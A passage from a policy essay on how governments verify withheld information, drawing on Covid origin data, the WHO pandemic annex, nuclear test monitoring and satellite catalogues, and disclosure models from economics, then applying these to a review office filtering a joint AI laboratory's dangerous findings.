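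Health Policy Watch described the finding as the opposite of the Chinese team's preprint, which reported no virus in swabs from 18 animal species. The two claims are compatible, because the raccoon dog material came from samples taken from stalls and equipment rather than from animals. WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) noted in its *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* that old photographs showed raccoon dogs on sale at those stalls. It called this further evidence that susceptible animals had been there, but not conclusive evidence of how the outbreak began. In a later analysis, the virologist Jesse Bloom found almost no viral material in the samples richest in raccoon dog DNA, which further weakens the link to raccoon dogs.

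GISAID told The Hindu (2023) that the decision to release the raw data "rests solely with the data generators". By its own rules, GISAID therefore concealed nothing when the Chinese data vanished. It also temporarily suspended the outside scientists' access, saying they had tried to publish before the Chinese team. One of them, Angela Rasmussen, said they had not planned a paper, according to The Hindu. Kopp and Corin, of the campaign group US Right to Know, report that GISAID said none of the scientists had answered its questions until it suspended their access.

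The Hindu also raised the possibility that GISAID cared more about keeping a supplier than about faster analysis. There is no evidence that China threatened to leave, but it would not have needed to. The leverage that helped Indonesia win fairer rules from the WHO can also make the people who run a database reluctant to offend a large supplier. A country that provided most of the joint laboratory's computing power could likewise capture the review office without giving it an order.

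The Chinese team published its paper in April 2023 and made the data public again. Scientists commonly withhold data until they publish, and that may have been the team's only reason. But it had collected the swabs more than three years earlier, at a place that might explain how the pandemic began, and other researchers could have started checking the results in 2020.

### What SAGO did not receive

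SAGO, a panel of 27 experts, published its report on the origins of the virus in June 2025. WHO (2025) said much of the information needed to evaluate every hypothesis was still missing. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said China had not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, more detailed information on animals sold at markets in Wuhan, or information on research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

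The WHO had requested these items repeatedly, so their absence is good evidence of deliberate withholding rather than clerical error, but it does not show why they were withheld. A government might withhold laboratory records because they show an accident or unrelated military work, or because it refuses on principle to let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

Other governments besides China also held evidence back. Tedros said the WHO knew of other governments' intelligence reports on the origins and had asked for them, but neither it nor SAGO had seen the reports or the underlying data. Some of the reports' conclusions were public, which is about as much as an agency would include in a version cleared for wider sharing.

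SAGO still reached a provisional judgement. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that certainty is impossible until more data become available. That evidence includes only what governments and scientists have chosen to release, so the published literature might look much the same even if the missing laboratory records pointed to an accident.

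### The Pandemic Agreement

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many poorer countries shared samples quickly and then waited longest for vaccines. The WHO's members tried to address this in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic, manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, treatments and tests to the WHO and reserve another 10% for it at cost. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they complete an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

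WHO member states missed their May 2026 deadline for the pandemic agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and gave themselves another year. In September the health policy scholar Suerie Moon described the agreement as in "continued limbo" in NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). When two weeks of talks in Geneva ended on 13 November, Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs them, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that members still aim to finish by May 2027. Outsiders have had to rely on such statements and on delegates' accounts because journalists could not attend the September round,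 which Patnaik complained about in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (2026).

The main dispute is over who would control the data. Suppose a laboratory in Kenya sequences a new virus. Under the Africa Group's "federated model", Kenya or a regional centre would keep the samples and raw data. A German vaccine company could use them only after accepting the centre's terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The European Union's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases, some of them open, under common rules. The company might be able to read the sequence immediately. The EU does not want the full contractual duties to apply from the earliest stage of research.

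Buder (2026) points out in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that both plans include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to its sequences. Neither plan would give the WHO sole control of the data. The African plan is closer to originator control, with countries instead of spy agencies as the originators. It has the same weakness, because any one country could hold up a scientist comparing viruses from ten.

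More than 80 developing countries have submitted draft contracts that would link access and benefits from the start. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, said suppliers would not trust "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The EU and other industrialised countries reply that rigid contracts could slow research, burden small companies, and push users to get data elsewhere. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the demand "transactional". Indonesia, which had stopped sending samples twenty years earlier, answered that there was "nothing unusual" about wanting to know what each side had promised (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

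Countries also disagree about when the duty to share should begin. Many richer states want a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Other governments want to assess the risk themselves first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may threaten nobody. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026) that countries like theirs would accept no obligation to share while richer ones rejected contracts and early benefits. A national assessment would often be reasonable, but it would also give a government that wanted to hide an outbreak a legitimate reason to delay.

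Open access also creates a security risk. Legal experts quoted in *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (Muhoozi, 2026) warn that people who download sequences anonymously can't easily be traced or held to their commitments. (The article attributes the hybrid model to the WHO, but the EU proposed it.) Registration would help with both problems, but it gives whoever runs the register a lot of power, as GISAID's users have learned.

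James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts that withholding data gives poorer countries much leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that companies can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that nobody can reliably prove which sequence went into a product. Indonesia had unusual leverage in 2006 because it had so many of the human cases. If a virus has reached forty countries, none of them has that leverage unless they all refuse to share.

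Love proposes enforcing sharing when a company applies to sell its product. A regulator could refuse to approve a vaccine until its maker had committed doses to the WHO, without having to trace the data used to develop it. This is more practical than tracking every sequence, but a small country that refused approval during a pandemic would mainly deprive its own people of the vaccine. The plan therefore depends on governments with large, rich markets to enforce sharing for everyone else.

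## Nuclear test monitoring and satellite catalogues

The WHO could only ask China for the missing records on Covid-19, because nobody outside China had them. Governments depend less on others when they can take measurements themselves. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests sends its members the raw data, so any of them can check its conclusions. The United States left its secret satellites out of a public catalogue, but France found 20 to 30 missing objects with its own radar.

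### Raw data for every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. A provisional organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were operating, according to CTBTO (2026).

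Most of the stations, 170 in all, will be seismic. They record the shaking from underground explosions, which differs from that of an earthquake. Eleven hydroacoustic stations detect sound from underwater explosions, and 60 infrasound stations detect low-frequency sound from explosions in the air. Another 80 stations collect radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to measure radioactive gases, which can leak from the ground after a test.

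The monitoring data goes to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty, printed in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), requires the centre to give all members "all data, both raw and processed". Members can also ask for the centre's techniques so they can repeat its analysis.

The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, sets out how the centre screens events. The centre lists all the signals that the stations detect, works out which events caused them, and estimates where and when each event happened, with margins of error. It then applies standard criteria to pick out events that look natural, such as earthquakes, or that look man-made but not nuclear, such as mine blasts. It also gives each event a number showing how well it meets the criteria.

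Suppose the centre marks a tremor as a probable earthquake, but a neighbouring country suspects a test. That country still has the original recordings and can analyse them itself. It can also give the centre its own criteria, which the centre will apply automatically at no charge. For instance, it could ask the centre to flag every event within 200 kilometres of a test site, however small. The centre sorts events but doesn't hide any, and under the protocol, member states make the "final judgements" about them.

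Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Daily Maverick that the organisation, unlike some similar agencies, does not classify its findings. News of a test would therefore become public very quickly, and the newspaper calls fear of this exposure a powerful deterrent.

This openness poses little security risk, because a recording of the shaking from a bomb doesn't teach anyone how to build one. The treaty has more cautious rules for inspections, which could reveal military secrets unrelated to testing. A country that has hosted inspectors may ask the organisation not to circulate unrelated information from their report, and the Director-General should make the country's proposed changes wherever possible. The report may also include inspectors' differing observations. A similar practice might have spared the OPCW some of its trouble over Douma.

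### The dispute over processing

Raw recordings from hundreds of stations are of little use to a government with no seismologists. Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) describes how this problem divided the countries negotiating the treaty. The United States, the only one that had run a prototype data centre, wanted the treaty's data centre to list detected events and leave all interpretation to governments. It argued that doing more would usurp governments' responsibility to judge whether others were complying.

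Members of the G-21, a group of mostly non-aligned countries, feared that this would shut most governments out of the decisions, because very few could analyse the data themselves. They wanted the centre to identify at least the events that were clearly natural.

Ralph Alewine, a member of the American delegation, coordinated the talks on the data centre. In February 1996 he offered three options and presented the one closest to the American position as the cheapest for the organisation. Other negotiators pointed out that it would be the most expensive for any country that wanted to participate fully. In an invented example, one central screening team costs $5 million a year. If the organisation cuts the team and a hundred governments each spend $500,000 a year on analysts instead, the total cost rises to $50 million.

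Germany was the first Western ally to oppose the American position publicly. In May 1996 the negotiators agreed that the centre would screen events by common criteria, apply members' own criteria on request, and provide some technical help.

The American objection had some merit, since a government without analysts won't notice if the common criteria are wrong. But without central screening, such a government would probably have relied on a powerful ally to interpret the recordings, with less chance of learning how the ally had reached its judgement.

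The protocol addresses the shortage of expertise in two ways. A member can ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, and the results are open to all members. The centre must also help countries develop national data centres, where their own analysts can work on the data.

In May 2014 about 100 experts from national data centres in countries as different as Japan, Paraguay and Zambia met in Vienna for a workshop, according to CTBTO's *National Data Centre experts share experiences and expertise*. In 2022 the organisation started a programme that gives poorer countries equipment, training and secure accounts for the data. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* lists recent courses, including one in 2024 on seismic and similar recordings for participants from 12 countries, among them Bolivia, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Yemen.

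A training course may not enable a country to contradict the experts in Vienna, and analysts who learned the organisation's methods may repeat its mistakes. But small countries also benefit from rivalry among large ones. American, Russian and Chinese analysts can study the same recordings, and any of them could expose a slanted report.

### Silent stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

The CTBTO does not own the stations. Host countries own and operate them, so a host can switch one off.

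On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket test at Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Outside experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the CTBTO said that four of its stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

The two Russian radiation stations nearest the blast site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, as Gordon (2019) reported in *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast*. Two more, in Siberia, stopped after 13 August. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) notes that Russia had seven such stations in operation, run by the Defence Ministry, which had also conducted the missile test. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*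 (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) puts the number of silent stations at five.

Russia's explanation was "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. At least one station was transmitting again by 20 August, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) discusses how likely this was to happen by chance. As a rough estimate, if each of the seven stations were out of action on 5% of days, independently of the others, the chance of at least four being out on the same day would be about 1 in 5,000. The real chance was higher, because one ministry ran all the stations and a single fault in a shared network could have taken several offline. But a shared fault fits less well with the stations stopping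 days apart, just after an accident involving the same ministry. The published evidence strongly suggests a deliberate shutdown but doesn't prove one.

Shutting down stations could not have hidden the explosion, since other stations had already detected it. It could have hidden what kind of device had exploded, because different devices release different radioactive materials, though perhaps not for long. A scientist at the University of Vienna (2019) modelled where the wind would have carried the material, and by 26 August was discussing reports of isotopes that indicated a reactor accident.

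Every member could tell that data was missing. The treaty lists the stations individually, so members know which ones should be sending data, and the data centre monitors and reports their status. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, also publicly named the stations that had stopped sending data. He could contact the operators, but only Russia could turn the stations back on.

The thirty governments that pay for the joint AI laboratory would have no such list to check against, because nobody can list its discoveries in advance.

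### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The accusation was politically useful to Washington, because President Trump had announced in 2025 that the United States would resume testing its own nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who made the accusation, referred to Trump's announcement immediately beforehand.

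The CTBTO responded the same day. Its network can detect nuclear tests with a force of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). Floyd said the network had detected no event on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later detailed analysis had not changed this result.

On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said the test had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd then confirmed in a second statement that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events" at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

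Floyd's statements are consistent, because a tremor can be real but too small to identify. Still, a reader of the first statement would probably have assumed the network had recorded nothing of interest. The CTBTO had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but its short public summary left out what turned out to be the most relevant detail. Member states did not have to rely on that summary, because they had access to the recordings.

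The signals came from PS23, a station in Kazakhstan, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). During the treaty negotiations, diplomats agreed to upgrade a station in Kazakhstan and move it closer to the Chinese border. This brought it nearer to China's Lop Nur test site without requiring explicit Chinese consent.

The locations weaken the American claim. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that the coordinates in Floyd's second statement are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. They are also about 60 kilometres from each other, which would be odd for two explosions at one site. These distances make a test at Lop Nur less likely but don't rule it out, because location estimates for such weak signals may be far off.

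An independent study, CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found no sign of a seismic event at the site in several public databases. The US Geological Survey recorded a magnitude 4.1 event that day, but about 200 kilometres away and at a different time. CSIS also cited Floyd's first statement as confirmation, although that statement did not mention the two small tremors.

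A country can muffle a large nuclear explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, so weak shaking does not rule out a Chinese test. It is not evidence of a muffled test either, since it could also come from a tremor unrelated to any test.

Inspectors might have found radioactive traces if they had reached the site quickly. Under the treaty, any member could request an inspection, and if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members approved, the team would have to arrive within six days of the request. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts that the United States wanted a simple majority but China held out for a higher threshold. Members cannot request inspections until the treaty comes into force, and neither country in the dispute has ratified it. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* concludes that, after so many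 years without an inspection, it is hard to settle the question objectively in favour of either side.

The shared data did narrow the dispute to what had caused the event at 9:18, since governments no longer had to take Yeaw's word that something had happened. The Security Council had no comparable recording to examine when it heard about Curveball's mobile factories.

### Satellites missing from the American catalogue

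The US military tracks satellites and debris with a worldwide network of sensors and publishes a catalogue of their orbits. The catalogue omitted secret American satellites but included French military ones. This was awkward for France, because anyone who knows when a spy satellite will pass overhead can hide equipment beforehand.

A country without its own tracking system could not easily discover the omissions. France built a radar called GRAVES, with software that automatically compiles its own list of orbits, as Michal, Eglizeaud and Bouchard describe in *GRAVES*. According to ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory that developed the system, the French Air Force uses it to predict when satellites will pass over France and over places where its forces are operating.

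SpaceNews reported that the GRAVES radar detected 20 to 30 satellites in low orbit that did not appear in the American catalogue. French officials concluded that most of them were American reconnaissance satellites. The radar showed that the objects existed and where they were going, but officials had to infer who owned them.

In June 2007 Colonel Yves Blin, deputy head of the space division at the French joint defence staff, said France hoped to use the discovery to persuade the United States to stop publishing the positions of sensitive French satellites. France would tell the Americans that it had seen "some things that you might wish to keep out of the public domain" and offer to keep quiet about them in return. *French Say 'Non' to U.S. Disclosure of Secret Satellites* also quotes Blin as saying France did not yet "have enough cards in our hand" to negotiate and wanted more information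 from a German radar first.

Serious negotiations had not yet begun, so the episode is evidence that France sought leverage, not that the United States made a concession. It also shows that other countries cannot always rely on a capable state to expose omissions for them. France proposed to remove more satellites from the public catalogue, not to complete it, and countries without radars would have known less than before.

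### AI findings that others could reproduce

Anyone with good enough equipment can find a weakness in elliptic-curve encryption, just as they can find a secret satellite. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately, and academic cryptographers had earlier rediscovered the attack that explained the DES tables. A government with capable AI models and enough computing power can examine the same mathematics without permission from the NSA or a filtering body.

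A government that searches a cipher for weaknesses and finds none learns less than it would from a seismometer that detects no explosion. The CTBTO knows roughly how large an explosion must be for its network to identify it, but nobody can say how good a search must be to find an unknown attack on a cipher. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a weakness exists. If its search would find an existing weakness 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If the search would succeed only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 44%, and the government probably wouldn't know which kind of search it had run.

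A successful search creates a different problem, because a government that finds a weakness may then be able to exploit it. If all thirty governments checked the review office this way, all thirty would have the attack and the filter would have protected very little. Checking the virus method would be worse, since a laboratory might have to make the virus to be sure the method worked. A government might also keep its result secret, as France offered to do, and use it to bargain for access to the office's other secrets, which would leave the other 29 no better informed.

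Test results from an unreleased model are much harder to reproduce. Suppose the joint laboratory's office reports that its newest model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 2 of 100 attempts. Another government could put the same 100 requests to its own best model, but getting 0 or 40 useful answers would not show whether the office had told the truth. The result depends on the particular model, so an outside expert would need access to it to repeat the test.

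Outsiders can still observe some of the physical activity around a model. Satellite images can show a new data centre being built, much as they showed Russian troops gathering near Ukraine in 2022, but they cannot show how a model running there answered a question about viruses.

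## What an excluded state can infer from filtered reports

A government that cannot repeat the joint laboratory's tests must rely on the review office's reports, most of which will mention nothing dangerous. In those cases, the models may have found nothing dangerous, the office may be properly keeping a secret, or it may be hiding something that its rules require it to release. The government can still estimate how likely a hidden finding is if it is willing to assign probabilities to its suspicions.

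### What silence is worth

Let *p* be the chance, before any report arrives, that the models have produced a dangerous finding. Let *h* be the chance that the office is honest, and *d* the chance that an honest office would disclose such a finding under its rules. Assume that a dishonest office never discloses one and that neither kind of office invents one. If the finding exists, the office stays silent with probability 1 − *hd*. If it doesn't exist, the office is always silent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a finding exists after a silent report is

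*p*(1 − *hd*) / [*p*(1 − *hd*) + 1 − *p*].

Suppose an excluded state puts the chance of a dangerous finding (*p*) at 20% and the chance that the office is honest (*h*) at 80%. If the rules make an honest office disclose every dangerous finding (*d* = 1), silence lowers the chance of a hidden finding from 20% to about 5%. If the rules let it withhold most of them (*d* = 0.3), silence lowers the chance only to 16%. More honest staff would hardly help under the looser rules, because the chance would still be 15% even if the state were certain that the office was honest.

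Under the loose rules, a dishonest office also has much less to fear from a leak. Suppose a leak shows that the finding existed all along. Under the strict rules, the office's silence proves that it was dishonest. Under the loose rules, the chance that it was honest falls only from 80% to 74%, because an honest office would usually have said nothing either.

A long silence can be more revealing. If each year brings a 20% chance of a new dangerous finding, an honest office under the strict rules has an 89% chance of disclosing at least one finding within ten years. After ten years without a disclosure, the chance that the office is honest drops from 80% to about 30%. Under the loose rules, it drops only to 68%. All these figures are illustrative, and an excluded state would struggle to estimate *p* because nobody has a long record of how often advanced models make such discoveries.

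The office could instead state each year that it had found nothing dangerous. If an honest office never lies, this statement would lower the excluded state's estimate of the chance of a hidden finding to 5%, the same as silence under the strict rules. But an honest office could not make the statement in a year when it was withholding something, and every government would notice that it was missing. To keep even the existence of a finding secret, the office would have to refuse to answer every year, even when it had nothing to hide. The excluded state's estimate would then return to 16%.

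### The seller who won't label the box

Economists have a more hopeful theory, in which the receiver can infer what the sender withholds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a single seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not label it falsely. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers would otherwise pay for fewer. Buyers can then assume that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will say so too, and the same reasoning continues down to the empty box. A seller who promises "at least six apples" must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven.

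*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which is to assume that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A government could read the review office's four pages the same way. If the most worrying test result they report is that a model helped with a weapon in 2 of 100 attempts, the government would assume that the results left out were at least that bad.

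A reader this sceptical would find the American agencies' joint statement on encryption alarming. The reader would reason that the agencies added "and widespread" because they could not truthfully rule out every immediate threat, so somebody must face one. But the agencies also had an innocent reason to be vague, because attackers might have learned where to look from more precise wording.

The seller in Grossman's model has no honest reason to withhold a label, since labeling costs nothing and harms nobody. A filtering body exists because some disclosures do harm, so an honest one will often withhold findings.

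The theory also assumes that somebody can check the statements later. Grossman's examples include the weight of a diamond and the number of malpractice suits against a doctor. Nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer specialist, because nobody can say what "best" means, and explaining the doctor's research might take four years of medical school. "Immediate threat" is similarly vague. The review office could make a precise claim about the virus method, but proving it might mean showing the method to the people it was meant to be kept from.

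An excluded state must also know which way the review office would like to mislead it. An apple seller always wants the box to seem full, but a review office might play down a finding to avoid a panic or exaggerate it to win a larger budget. A government that gets the motive wrong will correct in the wrong direction.

Grossman suggests that a seller who can't prove quality offer a warranty against something the buyer can observe. Few buyers can judge how well a car was built, for example, but they can all see it break down. Buyers become suspicious of a seller who refuses a full warranty, much as they do of one who leaves off a label. A review office could promise to compensate any government harmed by a finding it had withheld. This might work for an epidemic, though proving the cause would be hard. It would not work for broken encryption, because a foreign ministry may never find out that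 someone is reading its messages.

Real readers are also less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player chose whether to share private information with another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts they would try to. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An excluded state gets very little feedback, since it may wait years to learn what a report left out.

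### When the office may know nothing

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom suggested dropping this assumption but did not explore what would happen. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the related question of why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose release would change the share price but not the earnings. In one of Dye's two theories, which later economists developed into a standard model, shareholders cannot be sure that the manager has a forecast.

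The apple boxes show why this matters. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that half of all sellers have not counted, and that a seller cannot prove it. Buyers can no longer treat an unlabelled box as empty, because it may come from a seller who doesn't know. If they offer the price of *t* apples for an unlabelled box, sellers who know that they have fewer than *t* will leave the label off and hide among the ignorant. The price settles where *t* equals the average number of apples in all unlabelled boxes:

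*t* = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (*t*/100)].

The solution is about 41, so a seller with 5 apples can stay silent and be paid for 41. Even if 90% of sellers have counted their apples, those with fewer than 24 can still hide their count by staying silent.

An AI laboratory can claim ignorance more plausibly than most organisations. Its models may have found nothing, or they may have produced a result whose importance nobody recognised, as seems to have happened when GenBank's staff received an early coronavirus genome in December 2019. Governments that know this will be slower to blame the filtering office for saying nothing.

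A newer model, Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2026), is more encouraging. Although the sender investigates in secret and can misreport to a limited extent, a reader who is as sceptical as possible learns everything the sender discovered. But the reader does not learn what the sender never looked for, so an office that feared an awkward discovery could run fewer tests.

### Why a neutral body may not be believed

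Mediators face a similar problem when they carry warnings between governments close to war. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator's warnings can be credible if the mediator is biased towards the listener, but not if the mediator is neutral and only wants peace.

In Kydd's model, two countries dispute something they could divide, such as territory. One holds most of it and does not know whether the other would fight for more. A mediator has some evidence about this and can report it truthfully or lie. If the holder believes its rival will fight, it offers more, which makes war less likely.

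Kydd's illustrative figures show how strongly a mediator can be tempted to lie. The holder has 60% of the territory, and the mediator's evidence is right 60% of the time. Suppose the evidence suggests the rival won't fight. If the mediator says so and the holder believes it, the holder offers the rival half the territory, and the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator lies and says the rival is ready to fight, the holder offers 58%, and the chance of war falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore give the same warning whatever the evidence shows. The holder knows this and ignores the warning, even when it is true.

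A mediator who also wants the holder to keep its territory has a reason not to exaggerate the danger. In the same example, if the mediator and the holder would lose equally from war, the mediator is credible when it values the territory at least 78% as much as the holder does. But above about 138%, it would hide a real danger to stop the holder from giving anything away.

Kydd gives two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig openly sympathised with the British, and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks while Russian officials were warning that NATO might invade, and Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms. Russia was Serbia's friend, so its warning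 was credible. Kydd acknowledges another analyst's view that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then and that the threat of invasion was not important.

The statistical support is suggestive. Kydd cites one study in which neutral interventions were associated with longer wars than biased ones, and another in which countries that challenged the status quo did worse in a crisis when the mediator was their ally. The second result fits the idea that countries listen to their allies. But many of those mediators were great powers, which may have pressured their allies into concessions without persuading them.

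A filtering body's reassurances are more suspect than its warnings. Kydd's peacemaker always warns because warnings produce concessions, but an office that wants above all to keep thirty governments calm will always reassure them, because news of a possible weapon might start a race to build it. The governments would have little reason to believe the office even when there was no danger. They might believe the same reassurance from a reviewer who would rather see them alarmed than unprotected.

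Such reviewers are hard to find because people who know a lot about one side usually learned it by being close to that side, as Haig did with the British. Britain's cyber security centre was similarly close to the Americans when it vouched for the American encryption findings.

Kydd's argument concerns one task that mediators perform, and it assumes they face no direct penalty for what they say. A permanent office would damage its reputation if someone exposed a false statement, so it has a reason to avoid outright lies, but a weaker reason to disclose what its rules let it withhold.

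Kydd's later work is less favourable to biased mediators. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) considers mediators who try to build trust between two sides that each fear exploitation. In this setting, biased mediators fail, and so do those who care only about getting the sides to cooperate. In a single round of dealings, a mediator is credible only if it would rather see no cooperation than see one side exploit the other. The joint laboratory would therefore need an office that would rather let the project collapse than let the host country exploit the other members, and few officials whose salaries depend on the project would meet that standard.

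### Three reviewers instead of one

No single office can share the interests of thirty governments that disagree with one another. Several reviewers with different loyalties might do better, and they would also make fewer honest mistakes. If three reviewers judge independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong only when at least two are wrong. The chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

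Majority voting reduces both kinds of error equally. Other rules reduce one by increasing the other:

| Who can release a finding | Chance of releasing a dangerous finding | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| A majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Letting any reviewer release brings back the unilateralist's curse, and requiring all three to agree gives each of them a veto.

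The gain from majority voting shrinks if the reviewers are not independent. Suppose they rely on the same consultant, who is wrong 10% of the time, in half of all cases and judge separately in the rest. The majority is then wrong 6.4% of the time. If they always rely on the consultant, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add expense without reducing errors. Relying on staff who trained together or who use the same AI model to check results could have the same effect.

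Shared funding does more damage because it pushes every reviewer the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government funding all three reviewers threatens their budgets to keep a finding quiet and they all give in. The chance of wrongly withholding a safe finding then rises from 2.8% to 12.5%. Adding more reviewers funded by the same government could not bring it below 10%.

Shared rules can make extra bodies almost useless to an excluded state. Suppose the state starts with a 20% estimate that a dangerous finding exists. Three offices each hold the findings and can publish alone, and each has a separate 80% chance of being honest. If the rules require them to publish every dangerous finding, silence from all three lowers the estimate to 0.2%. If a shared rule book instead forbids publishing 70% of such findings, honest offices will stay silent about the same ones, and the estimate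 falls only to 15%, compared with 16% for a single office under the same rules. If each office still withheld 70% but decided independently which ones, the estimate would fall to about 10%.

### Rival informants

Independent reviewers help even if they all want the same thing, but informants with different aims can help in another way. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a reader will learn the whole truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one informant wants it known and can prove it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) describe this result in *Competition in Persuasion* and ask when competition between informants has the opposite effect.

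In one example, two drug companies each have a drug that works for 20% of patients. Half the customers always buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. If both companies reveal which patients their drugs help, each sells to 34% of customers. If neither does, each sells to 25%. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so both companies keep the information to themselves.

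The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each gains by exposing its rival's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed not to leave readers less informed than collusion would, whatever the informants want, only if each informant alone could reveal as much as all of them together. For the joint laboratory, this favours giving every reviewer the complete raw findings instead of splitting them into compartments, and having reviewers examine a rival's work, as the American weapons laboratories do. However, giving everyone complete access also gives spies more places to look.

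Their result assumes that informants act at the same time and lose nothing by revealing information. When informants take turns, each may keep quiet because speaking would provoke the others into revealing something worse. France had hoped to agree with the United States that neither would reveal information about the other's secret satellites.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, extra informants can leave the reader worse off, because each may disclose less in the expectation that others will disclose. When concealment is costly instead, one informant's disclosure can encourage the others to disclose. Reviewers at a filtering body who risk prison for speaking and nothing for staying silent are in the first situation, so adding more of them could leave an excluded state less informed.

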